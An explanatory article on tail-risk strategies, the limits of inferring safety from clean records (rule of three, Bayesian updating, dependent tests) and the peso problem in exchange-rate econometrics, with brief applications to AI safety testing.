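# Strategies that earn steadily until a rare catastrophe

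## What a tail-risk strategy is

A tail-risk strategy yields small, regular gains but carries a small probability of a very large loss. Selling earthquake insurance is a standard example. The insurer collects premiums every year, and the earthquake may not come for decades, so anyone who judges the business by its results in the meantime will see a long run of successes. The same pattern occurs in investment funds, engineering and software, and it makes good results a poor guide to whether a strategy is good.

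An invented example, the insurance seller, shows the arithmetic. In each period it has a 99% chance of gaining 1 and a 1% chance of losing 150. Its expected value, the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability, is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−150) = 0.99 − 1.50 = −0.51

So the seller loses about half a unit per period on average and will almost certainly lose money over a long enough time. Yet someone who watches for fifty periods will more likely than not see fifty gains of 1 and compute an average of +1. That record is accurate, but it doesn't include a loss of 150.

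If the rare loss were 50 instead of 150, the expected value would be 0.99 − 0.50 = +0.49, so the seller would make money on average. But a clean record, meaning a run of results with no disaster, looks the same for both sellers because every result is a gain of 1. A long clean record is some evidence that disasters are infrequent, but it is no evidence of how large they are.

### The shape of the risk

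A probability distribution lists the possible results of a strategy and the chance of each. Its tails are the extreme results at either end. The insurance seller has a long left tail because its worst result is far below its usual one. Statisticians call this lopsidedness negative skew. They measure skew by subtracting the average from each result, cubing the differences, averaging the cubes, and dividing by the cube of the standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely results vary around their average). Cubing keeps the minus signs and enlarges the biggest differences most, so one huge loss dominates the sum. A symmetrical distribution, such as the normal bell curve, has a skew of zero.

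| | Clean record | True distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Average per period | +1 | −0.51 |
| Most common result | +1 | +1 |
| Worst result | +1 | −150 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | about 15 |
| Skew | none measurable | about −9.8 |

Only the most common result comes out right in both columns.

The usual way to sell this kind of insurance in finance is to sell a put option. A put gives its buyer the right to sell a share at a fixed price, the strike price, up to a set date. The seller collects a premium at the outset and must buy the share at the strike price if the buyer demands it. In an example from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Investor Bulletin* on options, updated in July 2026, a share trades at $72 and a put with a strike price of $70 costs $2.20 a share, or $220 for a contract covering 100 shares. If the share is at $75 on the last day, the put expires worthless and the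 seller keeps the $220. If the share has fallen to $60, the seller must still buy at $70 and loses $780 after counting the premium.

The loss can be much larger than that. According to CME Group's *Explaining Put Options (Short and Long)*, the most a put seller can lose is the whole strike price minus the premium. Here that would be $6,780, about 31 times what the seller took in. A put is "out of the money" when its strike price is below the current price, and "deep out of the money" when it is far below, so that only a crash would make it pay. Someone who sells deep out-of-the-money puts on the stock market is a real-life version of the insurance seller. *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (Lo, 2001) describes the returns as positive most of the time, with infrequent but extreme losses.

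### Judging by results and judging beforehand

Investors commonly rank funds by the Sharpe ratio, which the economist William Sharpe developed in 1966 to evaluate mutual funds. It is the average return above the safe interest rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns, so a fund scores higher if its returns are larger or steadier. A fund that earns 8% a year when safe bonds pay 3%, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

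The Sharpe ratio is misleading for the insurance seller. If the safe interest rate is zero, the seller's true ratio is −0.51 divided by 15, or about −0.03. Over a record with no losses, the standard deviation is zero, so the ratio has no finite value. If the monthly gains vary slightly, the ratio is finite but very large. The problem is not limited to this simplified example. In *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) worked out which strategies achieve the highest possible Sharpe ratios and found that, for a given expected return, they are the ones with modest regular profits and an occasional crash. In a short sample, the income from selling insurance against rare events raises the measured return and seems to add no risk.

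Any such score relies on the past to predict the future. Sharpe's lecture slides, *Mutual Fund Performance Measurement*, describe how an analyst takes statistics from the historic record, such as the average and standard deviation of the past 36 months, and uses them to predict the same statistics for next month. This works if the past 36 months resemble the range of things that could happen next month, which they usually won't for the insurance seller.

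A policy is a rule that maps situations to actions. Funds follow policies, and so do people, other firms and trained AI systems. The insurance seller's policy is to sell cover at a price of 1 to anyone who asks. There are two ways to judge a policy. Outcome-based evaluation scores it only by the results it produced. Ex ante assessment asks what could happen under the policy before the results are known. For the insurance seller, that means reading the contract, finding the promise to pay 150, and asking how likely that payment is.

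Outcome-based evaluation takes few resources, is hard to dispute, and needs no access to the inner workings of the thing being judged. It works fine when failures are common enough to show up during the evaluation. Ex ante assessment needs that access, as well as an estimate of a probability that nobody can observe directly, so it can also go badly wrong.

In many tail-risk strategies, the regular gain is money or time saved rather than a premium collected. A factory that skips maintenance saves money every month until a machine fails. A program with its backups switched off runs a little faster and passes all its tests unless a disk fails during testing.

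### Pennies and steamrollers

Traders call this picking up pennies, or nickels, in front of a steamroller. *Tail risk in hedge funds* (Agarwal, Ruenzi and Weigert, 2015) lists the phrase alongside "selling earthquake insurance" as a common description of what hedge funds do. (Hedge funds are private investment funds with wide freedom in what they buy, sell and borrow.) A version of the phrase was in print 19 years before Nassim Nicholas Taleb's *The Black Swan* (2007), the book many people credit for it.

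The earliest version in Barry Popik's *Picking up nickels in front of a steamroller*, a collection of printed uses, is from February 1988, when the *Wall Street Journal* quoted a trader at the options firm Chicago Research and Trading who compared the work to picking up dimes in front of a bulldozer. When the firm was about to be sold in 1993, its president, Joe Ritchie, said the dimes had lately turned into nickels and pennies. By 1998 the bulldozer had become a steamroller, in a complaint from the managers of the holding company Leucadia that car insurance was becoming dangerous and not very rewarding. By 2002 a post on a traders' forum credited Ritchie with a version that had both nickels and a steamroller and applied specifically to selling options. Popik's collection traces the phrase only in print, and no one knows who first said it on a trading floor.

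The meaning of the image changed over time. The trader in 1988 thought a person could make a lot of money picking up coins as long as he watched the bulldozer. In later versions, the person picking up coins usually gets crushed. Both versions make the strategy seem somewhat safer than it is, because a market crash is faster and harder to see coming than a steamroller. A partner at Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed after Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998, used a similar image that left out the danger. According to a McGraw Hill teaching case, he likened one of the fund's strategies to "a giant vacuum cleaner sucking up nickels" that others had overlooked. The fund had borrowed heavily to do this, with leverage of 20 to 1.

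It is also easy to apply the phrase to any strategy that earns steadily, but some don't fit it. In *Risk and Return in Fixed Income Arbitrage*, Duarte, Longstaff and Yu (2005) tested whether it fits fixed income arbitrage, which means buying some bonds or interest-rate contracts and selling closely related ones to profit from small differences in price. Wall Street had lost heavily on these trades in 1998. They simulated five common versions month by month, with trading costs, and scaled each one so that its returns had the same volatility. If the strategies were equivalent to selling deep out-of-the-money puts, their returns should have been negatively skewed. Most were positively skewed. Large losses did happen, but even larger gains offset them.

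This is fairly good evidence, particularly because the simulations cover the crisis of 1998, but a historical record can leave things out. The simplest of the five strategies makes a steady profit while the gap between banks' borrowing rates and safer rates stays small. In the 16 years of data, that gap averaged about 0.27 percentage points and barely moved. Duarte and his co-authors point out that a similar gap had jumped to nearly 5 percentage points around the oil embargo of 1974, well before their data begin. Across versions of this strategy, too, the measured skew was negative about as often as positive.

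### Three sellers with the same record

Three firms that sell some kind of insurance can have identical records of ten years of steady gains for different reasons. One may be earning a fair premium for a risk it understands. Another may be charging too little because it has misjudged the risk. The managers of the third may know about the risk and be hiding it from the people whose money they manage.

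To break even against a 1% chance of losing 150, the insurance seller would have to collect a fair premium of about 1.52 in each good period. If it collected 2, its expected value would be 1.98 − 1.50 = +0.48. Buyers might still pay 2, although they lose on average, because a sudden loss of 150 would ruin them. Both sides gain from the trade, provided the seller sets aside enough money in the good periods to cover the loss.

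Catastrophe reinsurers, which insure other insurers against hurricanes and earthquakes, earn steady premiums until a rare disaster causes large losses. Lo uses them to argue that tail risk is appropriate for some, because they know the profile of losses and the probabilities for each type of catastrophe and set their reserves accordingly. He credits them with "full knowledge", which is an overstatement, since nobody knows the true chance of a great earthquake. But they do estimate the risk, charge for it and hold capital against it, and their customers know what they are buying. Bearing tail risk is not a fault in itself, since somebody has to bear the risk of earthquakes, and it should be somebody with reserves.

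American International Group (AIG), one of the world's largest insurers, is the best-known example of a seller that misjudged its risk. Before the 2008 financial crisis, it sold insurance on bundles of debt backed by real estate. The economist Simon Johnson wrote in 2009 that its Financial Products division made $2.5 billion before tax in 2005, largely from underpriced insurance on securities it understood poorly. The insurance on real-estate debt eventually lost more than $30 billion, or twelve years of profit at the 2005 rate. McDonald and Paulson conclude in *AIG in Hindsight* that AIG apparently believed its real-estate bets would not default and were "money good". A separate bet on real estate, made through its securities-lending business, lost at least another $21 billion. The journal version of the paper (2015) puts the whole company's 2008 loss at $99.3 billion and the government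 assistance eventually available to it at $182.3 billion.

AIG also shows that a seller can think about the insured event and still overlook part of its exposure. McDonald and Paulson stress that the way the company funded its bets left it open to something like a bank run. Even a correct forecast of defaults would not have been enough to get it through a period when everyone wanted cash at once.

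In *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, Rajan (2005) argued that fund managers have a motive to hide risk deliberately. He was then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, and the crisis was three years away. In his account, managers' pay depends on how their returns compare with those of their peers, and investors expect higher returns from riskier funds. A manager who takes extra risk without investors noticing therefore seems to beat the competition. Managers must report results periodically, so the easiest risks to conceal are those that bring high returns nearly all the time and severe losses with small probability, because the reports show no sign of them between disasters. Lo calls selling deep out-of-the-money puts a well-known trick of "unscrupulous" hedge-fund managers who want an impressive track record fast.

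The line between misjudging a risk and hiding it can blur, because a manager whose bonus depends on this year's return has little reason to look hard for next decade's loss. A manager who secretly sells puts is hiding a risk, but may well get a fair market price for them. The investors still have reason to complain, because they are paying high fees for what they believe is skill, when in effect they own an insurance company that may have no reserves.

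## What a record without a disaster can prove

An investor who can't see inside a firm has only its record to go on, and what a clean record proves depends on how likely it was to come out clean anyway. Suppose a strategy has a probability p of disaster in each period, and the periods are independent, so one period's result doesn't change the odds in the next. The strategy gets through one period safely with probability 1 − p, through two with (1 − p) × (1 − p), and through n with

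(1 − p)^n

For the insurance seller, p is 1%. The chance of a clean record is 0.99^60 = 54.7% after 60 periods and 0.99^100 = 36.6% after 100. If each period is a month, more than half of such sellers will go five years without a loss, and more than a third will go eight.

### The rule of three

The investor has to reason from the clean record back to p. One way is to find the largest p that would still give a clean record at least a 5% chance. That p solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If an event never happens in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/n.

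Sixty clean months therefore give an upper bound of 3/60, or 5% a month (4.9% by the exact calculation). That is a disaster every 20 months on average, so the record can't rule out the insurance seller, whose disasters come once in 100. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 150, a seller breaks even if p is 1/151, about 0.66%. Getting the upper bound below that takes 451 clean months, or nearly 38 years, and helps only someone who already knows that the loss would be 150.

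If a program passes a million test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in a million. At ten million requests a day, that rate would produce about 30 failures a day.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in a 1983 paper called "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded surgeons of it, using published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood-vessel injury that cost a patient a limb or their life. The upper bound on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series.

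### Starting from a prior belief

The rule of three leaves out anything else the investor knows. Bayes' rule, which combines a starting belief (the prior) with new evidence, puts it back in. Say a firm is either a safe earner that always gains 1 or the insurance seller, and the investor starts with even odds. A safe earner is certain to have 60 clean periods, and the insurance seller has them with probability 0.547. The probability that the firm is the insurance seller is then

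0.547 / (0.547 + 1) = 35%

So five years of perfect results have lowered the investor's estimate from 50% to 35%. Lowering it to 5% requires odds of 1 to 19. Solving 0.99^n = 1/19 gives an n of about 293 months, or more than 24 years.

| Clean periods | Chance that the insurance seller is still clean | 95% upper bound on p | Probability that the firm is the insurance seller, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
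| 12 | 88.6% | 22.1% | 47% |
| 60 | 54.7% | 4.9% | 35% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 3.0% | 27% |
| 293 | 5.3% | 1.0% | 5% |

The wait grows in proportion to the rarity of the disaster. A seller with a 0.1% chance of losing 1,500 each period has almost the same average loss as the original, about 0.50 a period, but 60 clean periods lower the probability that a seller is of this kind only from 50% to 48.5%. Lowering it to 5% would take about 245 years without a disaster.

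The example also overstates what a clean record can usually prove, because its safe earner never fails at all. Usually the choice is between a small risk and a smaller one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, does this calculation for AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts that testers use to check whether a language model will produce harmful answers. Suppose a model is equally likely to fail on 1 prompt in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. A clean result on all 520 lowers the probability of the worse rate only from 50% to about 44%. A clean record can be strong evidence about failures that are common enough to have shown up. If the possible rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same result cuts the odds of the worse rate by a factor of about 14.

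The starting belief matters as much as the record. An investor who thinks that 10% of such firms are insurance sellers ends up at 6% after 60 clean periods, and one who starts at 90% ends up at 83%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, give the example of a new contrast dye for X-rays. The old dye caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new dye has reacted. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new dye's reaction rate. Starting from a belief that the new dye is probably about as risky as the old one lowers the upper bound to 0.11%. But that starting belief already put about 88% of its weight below 0.11%, so the 167 patients added little evidence, and the bound is only as reliable as the assumption that the dyes are alike.

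They also warn against using the upper bound as a best guess, because a seemingly conservative false-alarm rate can understate the chance of disease. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening program for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the false-alarm rate put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%. Updating their prior with those negatives gave an average false-alarm rate of 1 in 14,000, which put her chance at 5.3%.

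### Why the usual statistics fail together

Most people who examine a record compute its average and standard deviation rather than counting disasters. A t-test then divides the average by its standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of observations. By convention, a result above about 2 is good evidence that the true average is above zero.

Suppose the insurance seller's premiums vary a little, so that its clean months average +1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. After 60 clean months, the standard error is 0.026 and the t-statistic is about 39. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.95 to 1.05, which excludes the true average of −0.51. The true standard deviation is about 15, which would give a standard error of about 1.9, about 75 times larger.

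The missing loss would have lowered the average and raised the standard deviation, so its absence causes both errors, making the strategy look more profitable and less risky than it is. *Correlation between the Sample Mean and Sample Variance* (Shanmugam, 2008) gives the covariance of the sample mean and variance as the third central moment (the average cubed deviation from the mean, which also determines skew) divided by the sample size. When skew is negative, this covariance is negative too, so samples with too high an average tend to have too low a variance. For the insurance seller over 60 periods, the correlation is −0.9998.

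If exactly one of the 60 months brings the loss of 150, the average is −1.52, the standard error is about 2.5, and the t-statistic is −0.6. An analyst would conclude that the data are too noisy to support a conclusion. The test therefore gives a statistically significant result when the sample has missed the disaster, but not when the sample contains it. In *On the correlation of the mean and the variance in samples*, Neyman (1926) urged great caution in applying this test to data that might not follow a bell curve. Economists call the wider difficulty of drawing inferences from samples that may have missed a rare disaster the peso problem.

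A better test won't fix this by itself. Suppose a strategy gains 1 each period, except for a 1-in-6,000 chance of losing 6,000. Its true average is slightly below zero, yet 99% of its 60-period records show no loss. For any sample size, one can construct a similar strategy whose disaster is rare enough to stay out of the sample and large enough to cancel the gains. Bahadur and Savage turned this into a theorem in 1956. As *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) states it, if the data could come from any distribution with a finite mean, a test that limits its false-alarm rate to 5% has at most a 5% chance of detecting a mean that really is above the threshold, which is no better than a test that ignores the data. The t-test does worse because it doesn't limit the false-alarm rate. Romano (2004), in *On Non-parametric Testing, the Uniform Behaviour of the t-test, and Related Problems*,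 notes that for most such broad classes of distributions, the t-test's worst-case false-alarm rate is 100% at every sample size.

The solution is to assume something about the tail. A known limit on the worst loss makes valid tests possible. In *A More Robust t-Test*, Müller (2020) instead assumes that the extreme tails follow a standard mathematical shape, and estimates each tail from the eight most extreme observations on its side. In his simulations, this gives far fewer false alarms than the ordinary t-test. His method should work well if bad months are smaller versions of the disaster. It can't help much with the insurance seller, whose eight worst months without a disaster are just months with slightly low premiums.

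### When the periods are not independent

These calculations depend on the number of independent trials, and real records often contain fewer than they seem to. A fund that sells puts on 500 different shares doesn't run 500 independent trials a month, because one crash would hit nearly all of them. Months within the same calm stretch of the economy aren't fully independent either.

A common correction divides n by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. If 60 months fall into five clusters of 12 with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 6.5 and the effective sample is about nine months. The upper bound on p then rises from 5% to roughly 28%. Kaur cautions that this substitution is only an approximation, but it moves the bound in the right direction. In AI testing, the clusters are often prompts from the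 same template or repeated answers to a single prompt. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures in three tries, while several prompts failed all three times. More tries on a prompt that never fails add little information about the other prompts.

When tests may be dependent, a longer clean record can even justify less confidence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who is 75% sure, before testing, that a safety program fails on no more than 1 demand in 100,000. She wants to show that it fails on no more than 1 in 10,000. If she is certain the tests are independent, each clean test raises her confidence. If she has some doubt about their independence, the lowest confidence she can justify rises at first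 and then falls. Even a good program should fail eventually, but the results could stay clean forever if every test is too easy or the checking procedure misses failures. After enough clean tests, faulty testing starts to look like the better explanation.

If the program might have no faults, confidence no longer declines as testing continues, but it still has a limit. With a 70% prior belief that the program is fault-free and a 10% suspicion that the tests are positively dependent, the formula gives a confidence that levels off at about 87.5%, however long the testing continues.

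### When the sample does contain disasters

Even a record that includes a few disasters often understates their average cost when the tails are very heavy, meaning that the largest events are many times larger than the typical ones. Suppose 90% of disasters cost 100, 9% cost 1,000, 0.9% cost 10,000 and 0.1% cost 100,000. The true average is 370. But about 90% of samples of ten disasters include neither of the two largest kinds, and those samples average about 182. Because a few samples come out far too high, the sample average is correct on average even though it is too low most of the time.

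Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, tried to estimate the missing part for war. They collected 565 conflicts since AD 1 that killed more than 3,000 people, and scaled the deaths to today's population. The tail was so heavy that the usual formulas implied an infinite average. That is impossible, since a war can't kill more people than exist. They therefore transformed each death toll y, using a lower threshold L and the world population H:

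z = L − H × ln((H − y) / (H − L))

This barely changes tolls far below H but stretches those near H toward infinity, so they could fit a standard heavy-tailed curve. They then converted the curve back to real deaths and computed its average, which they call the shadow mean because it includes possible events missing from the data. For conflicts above 145,000 scaled deaths, the observed average was 17.7 million and the shadow mean 36.9 million. Across six thresholds, the shadow mean was 1.85 to 2.88 times the observed one. Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) puts the ratio at three or more.

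The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size. Historians' estimates of the dead in a single eighth-century rebellion in China run from 8 million to 36 million, but the very heavy tail remained in more than 99% of trials in which Cirillo and Taleb randomly dropped up to a tenth of the conflicts above their threshold. The assumption that the fitted curve holds for death tolls up to the whole world population is harder to check, because no conflict in the data killed more than 19% of the world's population.

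Their data also include a long gap without a great war. Wars that killed at least 5 million people, by unscaled counts, came 93 years apart on average. If such wars arrive at random at a constant rate, the chance of 60 years without one is about 52%, close to the insurance seller's chance of 60 clean months. They conclude that the gap does not prove that great wars have become less likely.

### What would shorten the wait

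These waiting times assume that the investor learns only by watching results. An investor can learn about the loss of 150 by spending an hour reading the insurance seller's contract, but not by watching any number of clean periods. Knowing how similar firms have fared gives a better starting belief than even odds. Records of near-failures can also help if small and large failures have the same causes.

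An inspection can provide as much evidence as many years of results. Suppose an auditor detects hidden options 90% of the time when they are there and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when they aren't. If the auditor finds nothing, the odds that the firm is an insurance seller fall by a factor of nine, as much as they would after 219 clean months. If the probability was 35% after 60 clean months, the inspection lowers it to about 6%. Kaur uses the same two rates for a skilled, deliberate attempt to make an AI model misbehave. One such attempt that fails provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed list, when the question is whether the model's failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000.

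How much an inspection proves depends on the gap between how often it flags bad cases and how often it flags good ones. An auditor who raises the alarm at 90% of bad firms and 85% of good ones provides very little evidence either way. Measuring the first rate requires known bad cases, such as a set of accounts with options deliberately hidden in it, or a model that the testers know can do the harm they are testing for. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them, and without that figure nobody can work out how much evidence a clean inspection provides.

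## The peso problem in econometrics

The peso problem is named after the Mexican peso, which Mexico's government held at 12.5 to the US dollar from April 1954 to August 1976. In the early 1970s, peso deposits paid substantially more interest than dollar deposits. Anyone who changed dollars into pesos, collected the higher interest and changed the money back at the same rate earned more than they would have in dollars, which looked like free profit. At the end of August 1976 the government let the peso float, and it fell by about 46% against the dollar. An investor earning an extra 3% a year would need about 21 years to make up for a fall of that size.

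The higher interest may have been just a fair payment for the risk of a devaluation, a sudden cut in the currency's value. An economist whose data stopped in July 1976 would have seen the higher interest but not the devaluation. More generally, the Philadelphia Fed's *Understanding Asset Values* (2000) explains that a market can seem to be malfunctioning because its prices allow for an extreme outcome that is possible but unlikely.

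Economists often credit Milton Friedman with the term, but Lewis (1995), in *Puzzles in International Financial Markets*, writes that he "allegedly" used it first, to explain the high peso interest rates. She traces the first written discussion to Kenneth Rogoff's doctoral dissertation at MIT, *Essays on expectations and exchange rate volatility* (1980). Rogoff studied peso futures, which are contracts that fix a price today for pesos delivered later, from June 1974 to June 1976. If futures prices are unbiased forecasts, a line fitted to later exchange rates against futures prices should have a slope of one. The slope he found was different, and he argued that traders might have been expecting a devaluation. The peso was devalued two months after his data ended. William Krasker's paper on the peso problem in tests of currency markets also appeared in 1980.

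The idea is older than the name. Obstfeld (1987), in *Peso Problems, Bubbles, and Risk in the Empirical Assessment of Exchange-Rate Behavior*, credits Rogoff with noticing the effect on statistical tests, and Stephen Salant and Dale Henderson with the first theory of this kind, which concerned gold prices when governments might intervene in the market. *I discovered the peso problem* (2013) traces the idea much further back, to the American economist Irving Fisher, who compared Indian bonds payable in rupees with Indian bonds payable in sterling, both of which traded in London in the late nineteenth century. The gap between their yields reflected how far investors expected the rupee to fall.

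### How a correct forecast can look biased

Let S be the dollar value of a peso today. Suppose that each month there is a probability π that the peso loses a share J of its value, and that otherwise it stays where it is. Its expected value next month is

(1 − π) × S + π × (1 − J) × S = (1 − πJ) × S

A forward rate is a price agreed today for currency delivered later. If traders know π and J and want no extra reward for bearing risk, the one-month forward rate will equal the expected value of next month's exchange rate, which is πJ below today's rate. Peso deposits must then pay about πJ more per month than dollar deposits. Otherwise someone could borrow in one currency, lend in the other, and lock in a riskless profit with a forward contract.

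The forecast error is the actual rate minus the forward rate. As a share of S, it is +πJ in a month without a devaluation and −(1 − π)J in a month with one. The average, weighted by the probabilities, is

(1 − π) × πJ − π × (1 − π)J = 0

So the forecast is right on average but wrong every month, and it errs in the same direction until the devaluation comes. With π at 2% and J at 40%, the forward rate is 0.8% below today's rate. A trader who buys pesos forward gains 0.8% in each quiet month and loses 39.2% in a devaluation. These returns follow the same pattern as an insurance seller's, at a price that breaks even on average. The chance that two years of data contain no devaluation is 0.98^24, or 62%.

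Suppose an economist has 24 months of these errors and uses a t-test to check whether their average is zero. Suppose also that ordinary fluctuations add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5% a month.

| Devaluations in 24 months | Probability | Average error per month | Typical t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | +0.8% | about 8 |
| 1 | 30% | −0.9% | about −0.5 |
| 2 | 7% | −2.5% | about −1.1 |

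Traders price the peso correctly in every row, but none of the averages is close to zero. As with the insurance seller, the t-test gives a significant result only when the sample has missed the disaster. The economist then concludes that the market is inefficient, meaning that its prices don't reflect available information. A test designed to give a false positive 5% of the time therefore gives one about 62% of the time.

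Rogoff's kind of test fails too. Suppose the monthly risk of devaluation drifts between 1% and 3% as political news changes, so the forward rate is between 0.4% and 1.2% below today's rate. In a sample with no devaluation, the exchange rate doesn't move at all. A line fitted to the actual changes against the predicted ones has a slope of zero instead of one. The errors are also serially correlated, meaning each one helps to predict the next, because each equals that month's πJ and fear of a devaluation fades slowly. Traders in this example are using all their information, but economists usually treat predictable errors as evidence that traders are wasting some.

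According to Lewis, Krasker worked through an example of a hyperinflation to measure how far the peso problem could distort the false-alarm rates of such tests. The rare event in a hyperinflation is a reform that ends it, and until the reform comes, the currency keeps falling faster than the forward rate predicts. An analyst who knows the size of the distortion can correct for it by raising the threshold for the t-statistic until false alarms are back to 5%. In the peso example, the threshold would be roughly 10 instead of the usual 2.

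The correction requires values for π and J, which can't be estimated from a sample without a devaluation. Such a sample also gives the test little power. Two quiet years have a 62% chance of occurring if traders are right about the 2% risk and a 100% chance if there is no risk, so they favor the second explanation by only 1.6 to 1. This makes it easy to abuse the peso problem as an excuse, since any steady profit could be payment for a disaster that hasn't happened yet.

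The 1976 devaluation showed that traders were right to worry, but it did not show that they had judged the size of the risk correctly. If the risk had been 2% a month throughout the 22 years of the peg, the peg would have had about a 0.5% chance of lasting that long. Either the risk was lower for most of that time or Mexico was very lucky.

### Currencies that float

The problem is easy to see with a fixed exchange rate, which stays still until it jumps. Floating rates move every day and present a stranger puzzle. Obstfeld compared interest rates with the dollar's movements against four currencies from February 1975 to January 1985. In theory, a currency with higher interest should fall by enough to cancel the advantage, which would give a slope of one. The slopes were all negative, from about −0.5 for the French franc to −2.2 for the yen, so currencies with higher interest tended to rise.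 Economists call this the forward discount puzzle.

His model shows how rational traders could produce this pattern. The exchange rate s(t), the logarithm of the price of foreign currency, depends on the money supply m(t), also in logarithms, and on where traders expect the rate to go next:

s(t) = λ × [expected s(t+1) − s(t)] + m(t)

The number λ measures how strongly today's rate responds to expected changes. Each period there is a probability π that the government permanently expands the money supply by an amount μ, which would make the home currency fall. As long as this doesn't happen, the threatened expansion shrinks on average to a fraction ρ of its previous size each period, because traders take an old threat less seriously. Working out what traders should expect gives

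expected change = πρμ / [1 + λ − λ(1 − π)ρ]

If the expansion doesn't come and there are no other shocks, the actual change is

actual change = −(1 − ρ) × λ × expected change

The minus sign means that the exchange rate moves in the opposite direction from the forecast when no expansion comes. Traders expect the home currency to fall because it might fall a long way, but each period without an expansion makes the threat smaller, so the currency rises a little. For example, if π is 2%, μ is 40%, ρ is 0.95 and λ is 10, traders expect the price of foreign currency to rise by 0.45% next period. In the 98% of cases without an expansion, the price falls by about 0.22%. An economist who fits a line through a sample of such periods will get a slope of about −0.5, even though every forecast was correct.

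In Obstfeld's model, the typical size of the errors also depends on past information, as he and Robert Cumby had already found in real currency data. This is another reason to distrust the usual standard errors, since the simplest formulas assume that the typical size stays constant. But Obstfeld did not estimate the probability of a monetary expansion in any of the four countries, so his model shows only that traders who make no mistakes could have generated the puzzle, not that they did.

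### Missing events, too few events and slow learning

Economists use "peso problem" for several situations that have different remedies. In the Mexican futures data, the event never occurred. In other samples it does occur, but less often than its probability implies. Lewis points out that, strictly speaking, the problem arises whenever the sample has an unrepresentative number of events, including too many. With π at 2%, 50 months of data give the right average only if they contain exactly one devaluation. The chance of that is 37%, compared with 36% for none and 26% for two or more.

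Evans's survey *Peso Problems* defines the term broadly enough to cover both situations. Under its definition, a peso problem arises whenever the possibility of sudden shifts in the distribution of future shocks affects what rational traders expect. A longer sample helps in either case, provided the chance of a shift stays roughly constant.

Slow learning also produces a run of forecast errors in the same direction, but the event has already happened. Suppose that a central bank may have changed its policy. Its currency would fall by an average of 0.5% a month under the old policy and rise by 0.5% under the new one, with random monthly movements of about 3% under both. If the policy has changed and traders start with even odds, they expect no movement at first, and the currency beats that forecast by an average of 0.5% a month. They update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, but the random movements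 make the change hard to detect, so they typically take about 53 months to become 95% sure of it.

Errors that traders make while learning about a policy shrink and then disappear, without a large loss that offsets them. In a peso problem, traders may understand the current policy perfectly, yet their errors can continue until the policy changes. One large error in the other direction then offsets many small ones.

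*Changing Beliefs and Systematic Rational Forecast Errors with Evidence from Foreign Exchange* (Lewis, 1989) applied the learning explanation to the early 1980s, when the dollar was repeatedly stronger than forward rates had implied. Americans' demand for money had risen around 1981, which tends to strengthen the dollar, and Lewis assumed that traders only gradually became convinced that the rise would last. In her simulations, learning accounted for about half of the error in the forward rates. If learning were the whole explanation, the forward discount puzzle should have faded by the late 1980s, but Lewis's later survey reports that the slopes were even more negative then.

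### Measuring the effect when the events did happen

The best way to measure a peso problem is to find data with many devaluations and see how leaving them out changes the results. Flood and Rose (1994) did this in *Fixes* with the European Monetary System, in which governments held their currencies close to the German mark but sometimes changed the official rates. Their daily data, from March 1979 to March 1994, include 54 of these realignments.

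They fitted a line through the interest rate gaps and the later changes in exchange rates. With all the data, the slope was 0.58 for both one-month and three-month interest rates. They then removed every observation whose forecast period overlapped with a realignment. The slope fell to 0.18 for one-month rates and 0.25 for three-month rates. The one-month slope fell by more than two-thirds even though they had removed only about 4% of the one-month observations.

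Flood and Rose put the bias at about −0.35 and call it a maximal estimate, because they compared a sample containing all the realignments with one containing none. Most real samples would fall in between. The 54 realignments were not all independent events. Even with all of them included, the slope was well below one, perhaps because traders wanted extra reward for risk or made real mistakes, or because 15 years still contained too few realignments.

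With floating currencies, economists have to infer the events from the data. Martin Evans and Karen Lewis estimated a model in which the dollar alternates between long rises and long falls, and traders know that the direction may change. According to Lewis's survey, this lowered the measured slope in monthly data by about 1.1 for the German mark, 0.7 for the pound and 0.1 for the yen. The effects were large for the mark and the pound, but much of the puzzle remained after the correction.

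More data would not settle the matter soon, because a full cycle of the dollar rising and falling against the mark took about seven and a half years. Lewis calculates that 30 cycles would take about 225 years. An earlier version of the work, *Peso Problems and Heterogeneous Trading*, could not distinguish a peso problem from the changing influence of traders who expect exchange rates to return to earlier levels. Economists have since made similar arguments about the high returns on shares and on borrowing in low-interest currencies to lend in high-interest ones, where a peso problem is also hard to distinguish from other explanations.

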